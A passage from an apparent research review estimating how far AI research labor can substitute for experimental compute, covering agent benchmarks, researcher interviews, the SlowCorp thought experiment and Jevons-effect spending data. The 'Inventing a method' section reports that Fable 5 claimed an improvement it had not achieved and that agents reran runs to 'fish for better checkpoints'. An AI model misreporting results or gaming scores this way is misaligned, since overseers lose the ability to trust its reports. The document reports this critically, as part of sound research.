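Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, paid them to read up on their topic, and took the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. They compare a model's attempt with the baseline by finding when the higher-scoring attempt reached the other's final score. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a final score that the model passed after 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. They average these multipliers over six attempts per task and then over the tasks. For models far from expert level, they use another AI model as the baseline and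 link the comparisons together.

The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, including chip time, while an expert's attempts cost $9,123.

In the notation of the earlier sections, this multiplier is a rise in A_K. If it applied to all of a lab's experiments, and if people already design those experiments as well as these experts did, it would raise the ceiling at a σ of 0.7 from 5 to about 11.5 times today's pace. Both assumptions are generous. The agents ran one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2 means finishing in half the time on the same chip. A lab that runs many experiments in parallel might gain less or more. The tasks also came with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, but with so few tasks, the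 drop could be due to chance.

The study also reports that the multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. The recent estimate uses eleven models, from GPT-5.2 at 0.28 to Opus 5.5 at 2.3. The 95% range for the recent doubling time is 1.7 to 5 months, and it hardly changed when Jaffe and Sherburn left out the two newest models or measured efficiency in other ways.

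Final scores have not accelerated in the same way. Relative to the experts' scores, they have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, and Opus 5.5's improvement over a naive solution was only 14% larger than the best experts'. The multiplier can rise much faster than scores because progress slows late in an attempt, when an expert may need many more hours for a small gain. A slightly better researcher can therefore save a lot of compute on these tasks, but would save less on tasks where scores keep rising steadily with compute.

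The models still had some poor experimental practices. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway through. Fixing these practices would presumably require little more than better instructions or some extra training.

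TasteVal gives agents the research problem, but choosing a better problem might save more compute than choosing better experiments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of pairs, while people agreed with each other on an estimated 77%.

### Thinking more and running less

In one part of their study, Jaffe and Sherburn kept the model the same and varied how much it thought. This is the closest anyone has come to measuring a trade-off between AI labor and experimental compute. They made Opus 5.0 keep working during an experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. The model searched the literature more widely, predicted results, and listed conditions for stopping a run early. It became 1.38 times as compute-efficient, but its attempts cost 53%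 more in total.

The table uses the study's average costs to estimate what it took to reach the same score with and without the extra thinking.

| | Ordinary attempt | With extra thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 40 | 29 |
| AI labor | $160 | $220 |
| Total at $2.50 per chip-hour | $260 | $290 |
| Total at $10 per chip-hour | $560 | $510 |

At the study's price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the extra thinking cost more than it saved. It would start to save money at about $5 per chip-hour, or if each experiment ran on several chips and the thinking cost no more than before. Labs therefore have much more reason to think carefully before a near-frontier experiment than before a small one. The estimate is uncertain because the 95% range for the efficiency gain, 0.86 to 2.18, includes no gain.

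An agent can also skip an experiment if it already knows the result. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The best models have closed about half the gap between guessing the previous score and the limit set by random variation. If the trend continued, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

### Agents with free hardware

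METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gave agents far more hardware in a study it published in July 2026. The study used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. Contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the amount of money one can spend on the agent before a person becomes better value. It first estimated that a 1% speedup takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. It based this estimate on interviews with two leading contestants and an AI model's guesses at the effort behind each record. An agent with a horizon of $2,500 gets the same 1% speedup for that money, but falls behind people at larger budgets.

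Six models each had one long run, starting from a record set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found only random variation, so their horizons were zero. The best model, Opus 4.8, had a horizon of $3,300. That figure depends heavily on the estimate of what a 1% gain costs people. It drops to $120 if the cost is $1,000 and rises to $14,400 if the cost is $10,000.

Experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its setup was wasteful because each agent had continuous access to 32 chips. The agents paid nothing for those chips, so the result also shows how agents behave when compute is free.

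The two contestants had to be more careful with compute. Each spent about $3,000–4,000 on chips across all their records, 25 in total. They said contestants mostly tested ideas on a single chip and moved to the full eight for the final experiments. If their other records resembled the six they described in detail, they used under $200 of compute per 1% gain. Opus 4.8 had used roughly $2,000 per 1% by the time it reached its horizon. Cheap labor could explain why compute made up a larger share of the agent's costs, but not why each gain took more compute. The agent may have had weaker ideas or run experiments that a person paying the bill would have skipped.

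METR thinks wasting less would not have helped the agents much, because they were running out of good ideas. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them small changes to settings. Newer models do better, at least on smaller problems. On four TasteVal tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plotted scores against spending, Opus 5.5 beat the experts at lower cost throughout, so it has no measurable horizon on those tasks.

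*ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) measured waste directly. It ran hundreds of tests on a simulated chip that replays the timing and results of real training runs. In one task, an agent with four chips had to decide which of nine optimizers to adopt. Within half an hour of training, it was clear that eight of the nine were too slow or otherwise failed the stated rule. A careful engineer would have stopped those eight there and finished in 4 hours. Opus 5.5 trained all nine to the end, which took 50 runs and 19 hours. Its answer was correct, and it used about $2 of tokens and $520 of chip time.

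Across eight models, agents spent 52% of chip time on work the answer required and 22% on unnecessary work, and left chips idle for the remaining 26%. Telling agents to keep every chip busy raised the share of unnecessary work from 21% to 26%. Pakhomov and colleagues got much better results by having agents first write a plan listing which early results would make other runs unnecessary. Ordinary software then followed the plan, stopped runs that no longer mattered, and called the agent when a result needed judgment. Across five models, this removed over 80% of the time lost compared with a careful schedule. For four of them, a run cost under $15 in tokens and freed as many as 57 chip-hours, worth about $390 at the prices in the optimizer example.

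This is a small example of the difference between short-run and long-run substitution, since the same agents used less compute once someone had changed their method. But for an agent that wastes 48% of its chip time, eliminating all the waste would at most be equivalent to having 1.9 times as many chips. Labs may also waste less than this, because Pakhomov and colleagues kept only the 9 of 28 task designs where waste was large and persistent. People also waste compute. *ComputeWise* cites a 2019 study of a computing cluster where successful jobs used, on average, 62% of their chip time after coming within 0.1% of their best result.

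### Cheaper tests of the same idea

The best examples of agents designing experiments that use less compute are in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026 by Prime Intellect, a company that develops open AI models. Its 153 runs tested 18 models on a version of the NanoGPT contest that counts training steps instead of time. The baseline took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 did best among the models, reaching 2,726 steps after nearly nine days with eight chips.

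The agents learned to deal with noise without being told how. In roughly 100 runs, 42 found that results differ much less between two tests with the same seed than between two with different seeds, and several models then rebuilt their tests around shared seeds. The stronger models repeated borderline tests on three seeds and used eight only when it seemed worthwhile, whereas weaker ones dropped whole families of ideas after a single bad result.

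Several agents built small simulations to avoid training runs. After one optimizer failed badly, Kimi K3 reproduced the failure on a simple mathematical problem and found a fix. The fixed version did far better in real training but still performed worse than the existing optimizer. In another case, Kimi K3 found settings that looked almost perfect in simulation but were slightly worse in training. Simulations can narrow the choice of experiments, but the agent still needed real training runs to find out which of its fixes mattered.

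Prime Intellect also compared the models at equal time, number of experiments, or number of output tokens. Fable 5 and Opus 5 led in all three comparisons, so they had not won just by running more experiments. The rankings are noisy because two attempts by the same model typically ended about 54 steps apart after a day.

### What the compute budgets show

Most benchmarks fix the compute budget. PostTrainBench, for example, allows ten hours on one H100 (*ImportAI 449*). In *RSI Arena* (2026), agents could choose how much of a 1,000-hour budget to use. Ten of them trained language models, which people then rated. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 hours, while two other agents used about 1,000 each and produced lower-rated models. Across all ten, the correlation between compute and rating was −0.21. The agents differed in skill, though, and a good one might have done even better with more compute, so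 this doesn't mean that compute was useless.

*Infrathon* (2026) comes closer to varying the budget. It tested six models on making AI software run faster, compared their best scores after different fractions of the budget, and added 72 shorter runs with two of the models. But a shorter run leaves less time for both thinking and computing, so it reduces labor and compute together.

All these budgets are small. A TasteVal attempt gets 40 chip-hours, while developing Olmo 3 took 6.9 million. OpenRSI, a group building larger tests, plans tasks of about 5,800 to 20,900 H100-hours per run. Tasks that large would reveal more about whether agents can plan experiments when a single mistake uses up weeks of chip time.

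### Inventing a method

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a harder test by Epoch AI. The agents had to invent a method for training language models that was as good as a recently published human method they had never seen. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the human method. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model a single score for each attempt. This method also uses written feedback, such as error messages, to teach the model where it went wrong. Inventions of this kind could get more out of each unit of compute.

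GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but only 15% for the same training time, because it slowed training so much. Even that gain seems to have come from existing methods that Sol copied. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although Fable 5 claimed one in its write-up.

When they got stuck, both agents used their chips to repeat nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described the reruns as being "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Repeating runs this way wastes compute on the repeats themselves and on the experiments others need to run to show that the result is false.

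The human paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but neither matched its result. They had trouble making a known idea work, so a lack of ideas can't be the only problem. The test covers only one invention, though, and some others may be easier to find.

Other tests also found little invention. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 solutions by originality, and none contained a component missing from the published literature. The same was true of about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts. But the human experts produced no such inventions either, and 72% of their solutions combined existing techniques. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to invent anything, or the tasks may not have required invention. Prime Intellect's agents also found no fundamentally new method, though they worked for up to nine days with eight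 chips.

### Why none of this gives an elasticity

The table lists what each of the main tests varied and which skill it mostly measures.

| Test | What varied | What stayed fixed | Main skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Model or person; amount of thinking | 40 chip-hours, coding agent | Choosing informative experiments |
| METR's speedrun study | Model; total spending | Number of chips, starting record | Improvement per dollar, from any source |
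| Pakhomov and colleagues | Model; instructions and tools | Question, number of chips | Choosing which runs to skip |
| Prime Intellect | Model | Number of chips, starting recipe | Designing cheaper experiments, along with choosing them |
| Owen and Bye | Model | 3,000 GPU-hours | Inventing a method |

None of these tests varied the relative price of labor and compute to see how the mix would respond, or had agents minimize the combined cost of tokens and chips. Most of the comparisons are between different models. A better model is a different kind of labor, so we can't infer from its advantage what would happen if a lab had more copies of the same model.

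The experiment with extra thinking avoids that problem, but it yields only one trade-off, in which about 35% more AI labor replaced 28% of the compute. The CES function can fit this trade-off with any σ, but the choice of σ changes how much more compute a lab could save by adding labor. If labor rose a hundredfold and the result stayed the same, the compute needed would fall by 59% with a σ of 0.5, by 82% with 0.7, and by 99% with 1. With a σ of 2, a lab would need no experiments once labor had risen a little over fourfold.

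To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to give the same model several widely different amounts of thinking and several different chip budgets, and run every combination on the same tasks. They could do this with agents long before any company agreed to vary its own teams' resources. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) piloted a related design with people. METR gave participants eight hours to make a training program faster and randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours. Randomizing the chip budget as well would show whether the better assistant helped more when compute was scarce.

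## Interviews and thought experiments about abundant research labor

Forecasters have studied what a lab would do with hundreds of times its usual research labor by asking AI researchers to imagine that situation or by reasoning about imaginary companies. They can't measure it directly because no lab has yet had such an increase.

### Five researchers and a 900-fold rise in labor

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to suppose that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, with the same skills and 30 times the thinking speed, which would provide 900 times as much cognitive labor. The supply of chips for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate, and the copies would run on additional chips, so they would not take compute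 away from experiments.

Each researcher estimated how long the company would then need to make several years' worth of ordinary progress in AI capabilities. The table gives the answers as multiples of the normal pace, along with the researchers' estimates of how much faster experiments would go for three particular reasons.

| Researcher | Overall pace | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible |
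|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× for 3 years' progress, 2–2.5× for 10, 3× for 30 | 30% faster | 15% faster | 5% faster |
| 2 | 3.3× | 1.5–2× | Less than from fixing bugs | More than from fixing bugs |
| 3 | 20× | 2–5× | 2–4× | 10× |
| 4 | 10× for 3 years' progress, 2.5–3.3× for 10 | 2–5× | 2–5× | "Massively" faster |
| 5 | 3× for 3 years' progress, 5–10× for 10 | 5% faster | 10–15% faster | 15–20% faster |

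Forethought summarizes the overall estimates as 2 to 20 times faster, although the lowest answer was 1.5.

Most of the researchers thought the time experiments take to run would be the main constraint. One said experiments were already waiting for chips. They also thought abundant labor would get more out of the same chips, but disagreed about how much. One argued good researchers already choose experiments well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could choose. Another suspected a few experiments produce most of the value, in which case better choices could matter a lot. The 2.3-fold gain that Jaffe and Sherburn later measured for Claude Opus 5.5 is closer to the optimists' estimates, though only on small tasks.

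The interviewees said that the time needed to write code usually limits how many small experiments a team can run, so cheap labor would allow many more. Large experiments would gain less because developers remove most bugs at small scale first. Labor would therefore help most with the experiments that use the least compute, but their results may not carry over to larger models. One researcher gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-1 and GPT-2.

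Researcher 5's estimates multiply to a factor of only about 1.5, even with a further 5% for better use of staff and chips. The researcher expected overall progress to be 3 to 10 times faster, which suggests other sources of progress. Interviewees mentioned several kinds of work that need few large experiments, such as writing better software around existing models and fine-tuning many specialized ones. The AI workers could also write high-quality training data for their successors, or earn money to buy more chips.

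### What elasticity do the answers imply?

If labor rises 900-fold, compute stays the same and the weight α is 0.5, a twofold speedup implies an elasticity σ of 0.5, and a twentyfold speedup implies 0.93. But the interviewers asked about AI capabilities, which also improve because training runs get larger. A company that made ten years' progress in one year would have only one year's growth in chips, so its software would have to improve more than ten times as fast as usual to compensate.

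If half of ordinary progress comes from more compute, doubling the overall pace requires software to improve 3 times as fast, and raising it twentyfold requires software to improve 39 times as fast. These speedups imply σ values of 0.62 and 1.05, respectively. With a σ of 0.62, unlimited labor could speed up software progress only about threefold, while with a σ of 1.05 the speedup has no ceiling. The interviews therefore don't establish whether compute would cap progress.

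Researchers 1 and 5 expected larger speedups over longer periods, which is what we would expect if labs gradually adapted their methods to abundant labor. Researcher 4 expected the opposite. The answers may also reflect different general views about AI progress, since one interviewee predicted a breakthrough on the scale of the Transformer within 3 to 10 years, and another expected diminishing returns once labs had made the easy improvements.

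Forethought found all five people through its authors' professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. All five also learned their trade when labor was expensive. They named many ways labor might replace compute, and the experiments on early stopping, code checking and small models confirm that several work. Their experience is a much weaker guide to how much compute 900 times the labor would save. Their estimates of the savings from smaller experiments alone range from 5% to tenfold.

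### Newer surveys

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports a larger set of interviews, from August and September 2025. Of the 182 researchers invited, 25 took part. Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews. Some participants saw it as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

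Fifteen of the 25 interviewees distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. If telling them apart requires experiments, a large increase in AI-generated ideas would make compute scarcer.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters, who are skilled generalists, gave 8%. A threefold acceleration is near the low end of the Forethought estimates, but the forecasters had to judge whether AI would automate research soon, while Forethought's interviewees assumed it would be automated.

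In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers which of their tasks AI could take over, but left open how much faster whole projects would then go. Nobody seems to have carried out the survey of research managers that Cunningham and colleagues propose.

### From a slow company to a fast one

Because it is hard to imagine a company with far more research labor than today's, Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, consider one with far less, which is perhaps easier to imagine. They compare three companies that use the same total compute, measured in years of running one H100 chip.

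| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading company | Typical of a leading company that has hired quickly | Equal to the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
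| Chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with the same chips as NormalCorp, but its AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt, who wrote most of the post, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is a similar improvement in labor, so it should speed up progress at least tenfold, and Greenblatt's best guess is 20-fold. Anyone who expects a much smaller speedup has to explain why this step would matter so much less than the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp.

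Complementary inputs would behave this way. Greenblatt and Lifland account for the difficulty of coordinating large teams by treating AutomatedCorp's 50-fold increase in staff as worth little more than NormalCorp's fivefold increase. With this adjustment, and ignoring differences in quality, effective labor changes about 160-fold at each step. The CES function with equal weights then gives these results.

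| σ | SlowCorp, compared with NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp, compared with NormalCorp |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81 times slower | 2.0 times faster |
| 0.7 | 41 times slower | 3.9 times faster |
| 0.77 | 31 times slower | 5.2 times faster |
| 1 | 13 times slower | 13 times faster |
| 2 | 3.4 times slower | 47 times faster |

The two steps are equal only when σ is one. A SlowCorp at least ten times slower than NormalCorp is compatible with any σ below about 1.1, including values at which AutomatedCorp would be only twice as fast as NormalCorp. The symmetry argument therefore relies on the assumption that labor and compute are not strong complements, which is the point in dispute.

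Greenblatt and Lifland anticipate this objection and compare it to growing wheat, where a hundredth of the water would ruin the crop but a hundred times as much would hardly help. They doubt that AI research is like this, because the compute it uses has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. If labor and compute worked well together only within a narrow range of ratios, the field should have left that range long ago.

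### The methods SlowCorp would have had

A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* pointed out, however, that the compute grew gradually, so researchers had time to adapt, and argued that current practices "are specialized to the current labor:compute ratio". SlowCorp's staff would hardly know how to use 625,000 chips per researcher, and an ordinary large training run would not finish within the week.

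The commenter suggests that companies that had always had so little labor would have split large training runs across many more chips to finish in a day, and would have automated far more of the search for good settings. Research on getting better answers by letting models compute for longer might have begun a year or two earlier. Such a SlowCorp would still be slower than today's companies, but much faster than one that suddenly had to use today's methods.

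The short-run elasticity determines how much losing labor slows a SlowCorp that is stuck with today's methods, while the long-run elasticity determines the effect on one that developed its methods with little labor. Suppose σ is 0.7 with today's methods and, as in Jones's model, reaches one once methods have adjusted. Someone who pictures SlowCorp with today's methods would correctly judge it to be 41 times slower than NormalCorp. AutomatedCorp, however, would be 3.9 times faster than NormalCorp at first and 13 times faster after adapting, not 41 times faster as reversing the SlowCorp judgment suggests.

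Unsuitable methods would slow down both companies. They make SlowCorp's disadvantage look larger and AutomatedCorp's advantage look smaller, so inferring AutomatedCorp's speedup from SlowCorp's slowdown exaggerates the speedup. The problem should also last much longer for SlowCorp, which has about 15 researcher-years to invent new methods and do its research. AutomatedCorp has 10 million, and the commenter expects it to fix its methods without much trouble. The objection therefore weakens the inference from SlowCorp more than it weakens the case for a fast AutomatedCorp. If AI systems could reorganize research within weeks, as Davidson suggests, unsuitable methods would slow AutomatedCorp only briefly.

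Greenblatt and Lifland also imagine aliens who have about as many chips as humans but have always thought 50 times more slowly. The aliens would have developed methods suited to their situation, so their progress would be a fairer guide to the long run. But nobody has experience of such a world to base a guess on, as the commenter found when trying to imagine an adapted SlowCorp.

### Aiming at smaller models

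Another commenter argued that the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, which did not multiply ten-million-fold along with compute. Greenblatt replied that a company can choose where its own frontier is. AutomatedCorp could limit its best model to about 10²⁵ training operations, a thousandth of what it might otherwise use, and run many experiments close to that size. This would shrink the denominator of the ratio that Whitfill and Wu use to count near-frontier experiments. At the post's figure for the speed of an H100, 10 million H100-years would cover about 30 runs of 10²⁸ operations or 30,000 runs of 10²⁵.

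In exchange, the company gives up a thousandfold increase in training compute. Greenblatt equates that with a bit over four years of algorithmic progress at the normal rate. At 20 times the normal rate, AutomatedCorp would make up the loss in about two and a half months, but at 5 times it would take ten months. The plan is therefore most attractive if smaller experiments speed up research a lot.

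The commenter agreed that the plan was plausible but asked whether researchers could have developed tool use or reasoning models by experimenting only on models the size of GPT-2. Such models may be too weak for these methods to have a visible effect, in which case even a huge number of experiments would not show that the methods work. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* supports part of this concern. Three improvements that work at any scale together made training a small model about 3.5 times as efficient, whereas improvements that depend on scale can bring gains of 10- to 50-fold or more.

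But GPT-2 is far smaller than the models Greenblatt has in mind. DeepSeek probably used less than half of the proposed target to train its reasoning model R1, so researchers could have discovered at least that kind of reasoning within the limit. However, if a method starts to work only in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, AutomatedCorp could test it thousands of times and still conclude that it was useless.

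## Spending evidence: what happens to the compute that is saved

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient, because cheaper steam power gave people more uses for engines. Economists call it the Jevons effect when total use of a resource rises after people learn to use it more efficiently. If the effect applies to AI research, labs that find compute-saving methods could end up using more compute than before.

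### When efficiency raises total use

Suppose a new method makes each chip-hour s times as productive, while the price of a chip-hour stays the same. An experiment then costs 1/s as much. The price elasticity of demand, η, is the percentage by which a lab's demand for experiments rises when their price falls by one percent. If η is constant, the lab runs s^η times as many experiments. Each takes 1/s of the compute, so total compute use changes by a factor of

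s^η · (1/s) = s^(η−1)

Total use rises if η is above one and falls if it is below one. The table shows what happens when compute becomes four times as productive.

| η | Number of experiments | Total compute used |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ×2 | ×0.5 |
| 1 | ×4 | ×1 |
| 1.5 | ×8 | ×2 |

Nobody seems to have measured η for an AI lab, but the CES function gives a rough idea of it. If the lab's labor is fixed and it values every unit of progress equally, then for a small improvement

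η = σ / (1 − compute's share of research costs)

The Jevons effect therefore occurs when compute's share exceeds 1 − σ. Every estimate of OpenAI's share for 2024 was above the 30% threshold implied by a σ of 0.7, but only some were above the 60% threshold implied by a σ of 0.4. When labor and compute are complements, abundant labor also raises compute's share and therefore η, since a lab with many idle researchers could use almost any amount of extra compute. But η would be lower if each further advance were worth less to the lab than the one before.

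If a lab has a fixed stock of chips, making experiments more efficient can't change its total compute use, because it has no more chips to run and no reason to leave any idle. A lab with a million chip-hours that cuts an experiment from 1,000 chip-hours to 250 can run 4,000 experiments instead of 1,000. It could also run 1,000 experiments that are four times as large, or use some of the chips to run automated researchers.

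In that case, an s-fold efficiency gain multiplies the value of an extra chip-hour by s^((η−1)/η). A fourfold gain raises this value by 59% if η is 1.5 and cuts it by 75% if η is 0.5. With η at 1.5, the lab would pay more for chips than before, even though it needs fewer for each experiment. Most labs fall somewhere in between, because they can buy chips but have to wait for them or pay extra.

### What happened with energy

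Economists have argued about the Jevons effect in energy for decades. They measure the rebound, the share of the expected saving that extra use cancels out. The Jevons effect requires a rebound above 100%. For a small improvement, the rebound equals η, so η must exceed 1.

In a 2007 review for the UK Energy Research Centre, Steve Sorrell put the rebound for household heating, cooling and driving in rich countries at under 30%. That figure counts only extra use of these services. It leaves out the energy needed to make the other things people buy with the money they save, and the economic growth that cheaper energy services can bring. Paul Brockway and colleagues reviewed studies of these wider effects in 2021 and concluded that they may cancel more than half of the expected savings. In the same year, Stephan Bruns, Alessio Moneta and David Stern estimated a rebound of about 100% for the United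 States, which would mean that efficiency saves almost no energy in the long run.

The wider estimates are harder to trust because efficiency and economic growth tend to rise together, and separating them requires strong assumptions. Epoch AI agrees with the economists who think efficiency usually reduces energy use, and adds that rebound varies a lot between markets. In its examples, more efficient water use has often raised total consumption, while better fuel economy in cars has mostly saved money.

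Energy use is probably a poor guide to AI research, because a house needs only so much heat, while a lab with many untested ideas has no obvious limit on the compute it could use.

### The argument that better algorithms raise spending

In early 2025 DeepSeek drew attention with V3, which matched or beat comparable models with about a tenth of their training compute. Many commentators expected AI companies to buy fewer chips as a result. Epoch AI argued that companies would buy more, for two reasons. Better algorithms increase what a company can expect from a very large training run, which makes such runs more attractive. They also make AI services cheaper and better, and if the services can replace other inputs such as human labor, customers will spend more on them in total.

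The second reason depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and everything else people buy, which differs from the σ of AI research. Epoch AI points out that if this elasticity is high, AI spending has a lot of room to grow. Wages are about 60% of American GDP, while spending on all computing hardware is about 0.6%.

The first reason is more relevant to research methods, but it doesn't apply to all of them. Epoch AI makes an exception for distillation, which gives the leaders little reason to train larger models. A better way of extrapolating from small experiments might be another exception, since it reduces the need for large ones.

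The record for ordinary computers is longer. The economist William Nordhaus found that the cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Epoch AI reports that spending on computers grew from a negligible share of the American economy in 1959 to about 1% in 2000. The share then declined, although computation kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that markets had become saturated, just as someone who already has a phone gains little from a second one. It expects AI to avoid saturation for as long as better models keep making new kinds of work possible.

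### Prices and quantities in 2025 and 2026

The cost of a given AI capability has kept falling, though estimates of the rate vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate that the price per token at a given level of benchmark performance may fall by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level. It also cites an estimate that the cost of solving a problem fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold a year on another. These estimates are for running models, and the cost of research experiments may have fallen at a different rate.

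Total compute has grown quickly over the same period.

| Measure | Growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| New AI computing capacity added each quarter | 2.5-fold a year | Since 2024 |
| World stock of AI computing power | 3-fold | 2025 |
| OpenAI's computing power | About 4-fold a year | 2024 and 2025 |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4-fold a year | 2023 to late 2026 |
| OpenAI's research compute spending | 1.8-fold | 2024 to 2025 (projected) |

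The first row comes from Epoch AI's chip sales data, and the next two come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives Anthropic's growth rate and puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Chip sales are a poor measure of research spending, because most AI chips do other work. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most resources had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and they used much of theirs to serve customers. The last row of the table is the most relevant, but it covers only OpenAI and relies on a projection for 2025. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending in 2024 at $5 billion on research and development compute and $1.8 billion on inference, so research took about 74% of the total. If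 the projection was right, research spending rose to $9 billion in 2025 but fell to about 56% of the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on compute.

The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) cites audited figures of about $19 billion for all of OpenAI's research and development. That total is consistent with $9 billion of compute but doesn't confirm it, since it also includes salaries. According to The Decoder, OpenAI projects training costs of nearly $440 billion by the end of the decade, so it evidently does not expect better methods to shrink its budget.

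Anthropic's accounts show that it earned more revenue from each dollar of compute while buying far more compute. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in early 2025, and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. Its quarterly spending nevertheless rose about sixfold, from $0.9 billion to $5.6 billion. Much of the improvement probably came from spreading research costs over more customers, so it isn't a measure of technical efficiency.

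### Did efficiency cause the growth?

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls the combination of falling costs and rising spending a "Classic Jevons Paradox". Epoch AI similarly argues that the growth in spending contradicts the idea that better algorithms reduce spending. But costs could fall and spending could rise even if efficiency reduced compute use, as long as something else increased it by more.

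OpenAI's growth shows how much the conclusion depends on what else increased compute use. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year, and that chips become about 30% more cost-effective a year. If these two changes alone explained the fourfold growth in OpenAI's computing power, η would be about 1.8. If new customers and investors would have tripled its computing power anyway, η would be about 1.0, and better algorithms would have had almost no effect on total use. If they would have increased it fivefold, η would be about 0.6, and better algorithms would have reduced total use.

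Causation may also run from spending to efficiency. Larger budgets pay for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and Gundlach and colleagues found that some algorithms save proportionally more compute in larger models. A company that buys more chips will then appear to have become more efficient.

Rental prices show that demand for compute has grown faster than supply, but not why. The price of a GPU-hour rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed an operating loss of $567 million mainly on compute bought at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts.

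Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how new techniques for training reasoning models reduced the cost of matching GPT-4.5's performance. GPT-4.5 took very roughly $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new techniques, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training could match its performance. OpenAI's spending on research compute still rose by a projected $4 billion the following year.

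The $180 million saved is less than 5% of that increase, so reinvested savings can explain only a small part of it. Part of the increase may be a true Jevons effect, because the techniques gave OpenAI a new and productive use for compute. The techniques also needed a lot of testing, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

Growing compute budgets are weak evidence against compute-saving technical change, because a lab can adopt compute-saving methods and still buy more chips every year. The ceiling on progress depends on how much useful work the chips do, so making a fixed stock of chips four times as productive raises that ceiling fourfold, even though total compute use stays the same.

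### How long companies can keep buying

Leading companies have been able to expand their compute faster than the world's supply grows because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% at the end of 2025. If they had 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five. After that they could grow only as fast as the total supply. To sustain fourfold growth, the world would then have to more than double its spending on AI infrastructure every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

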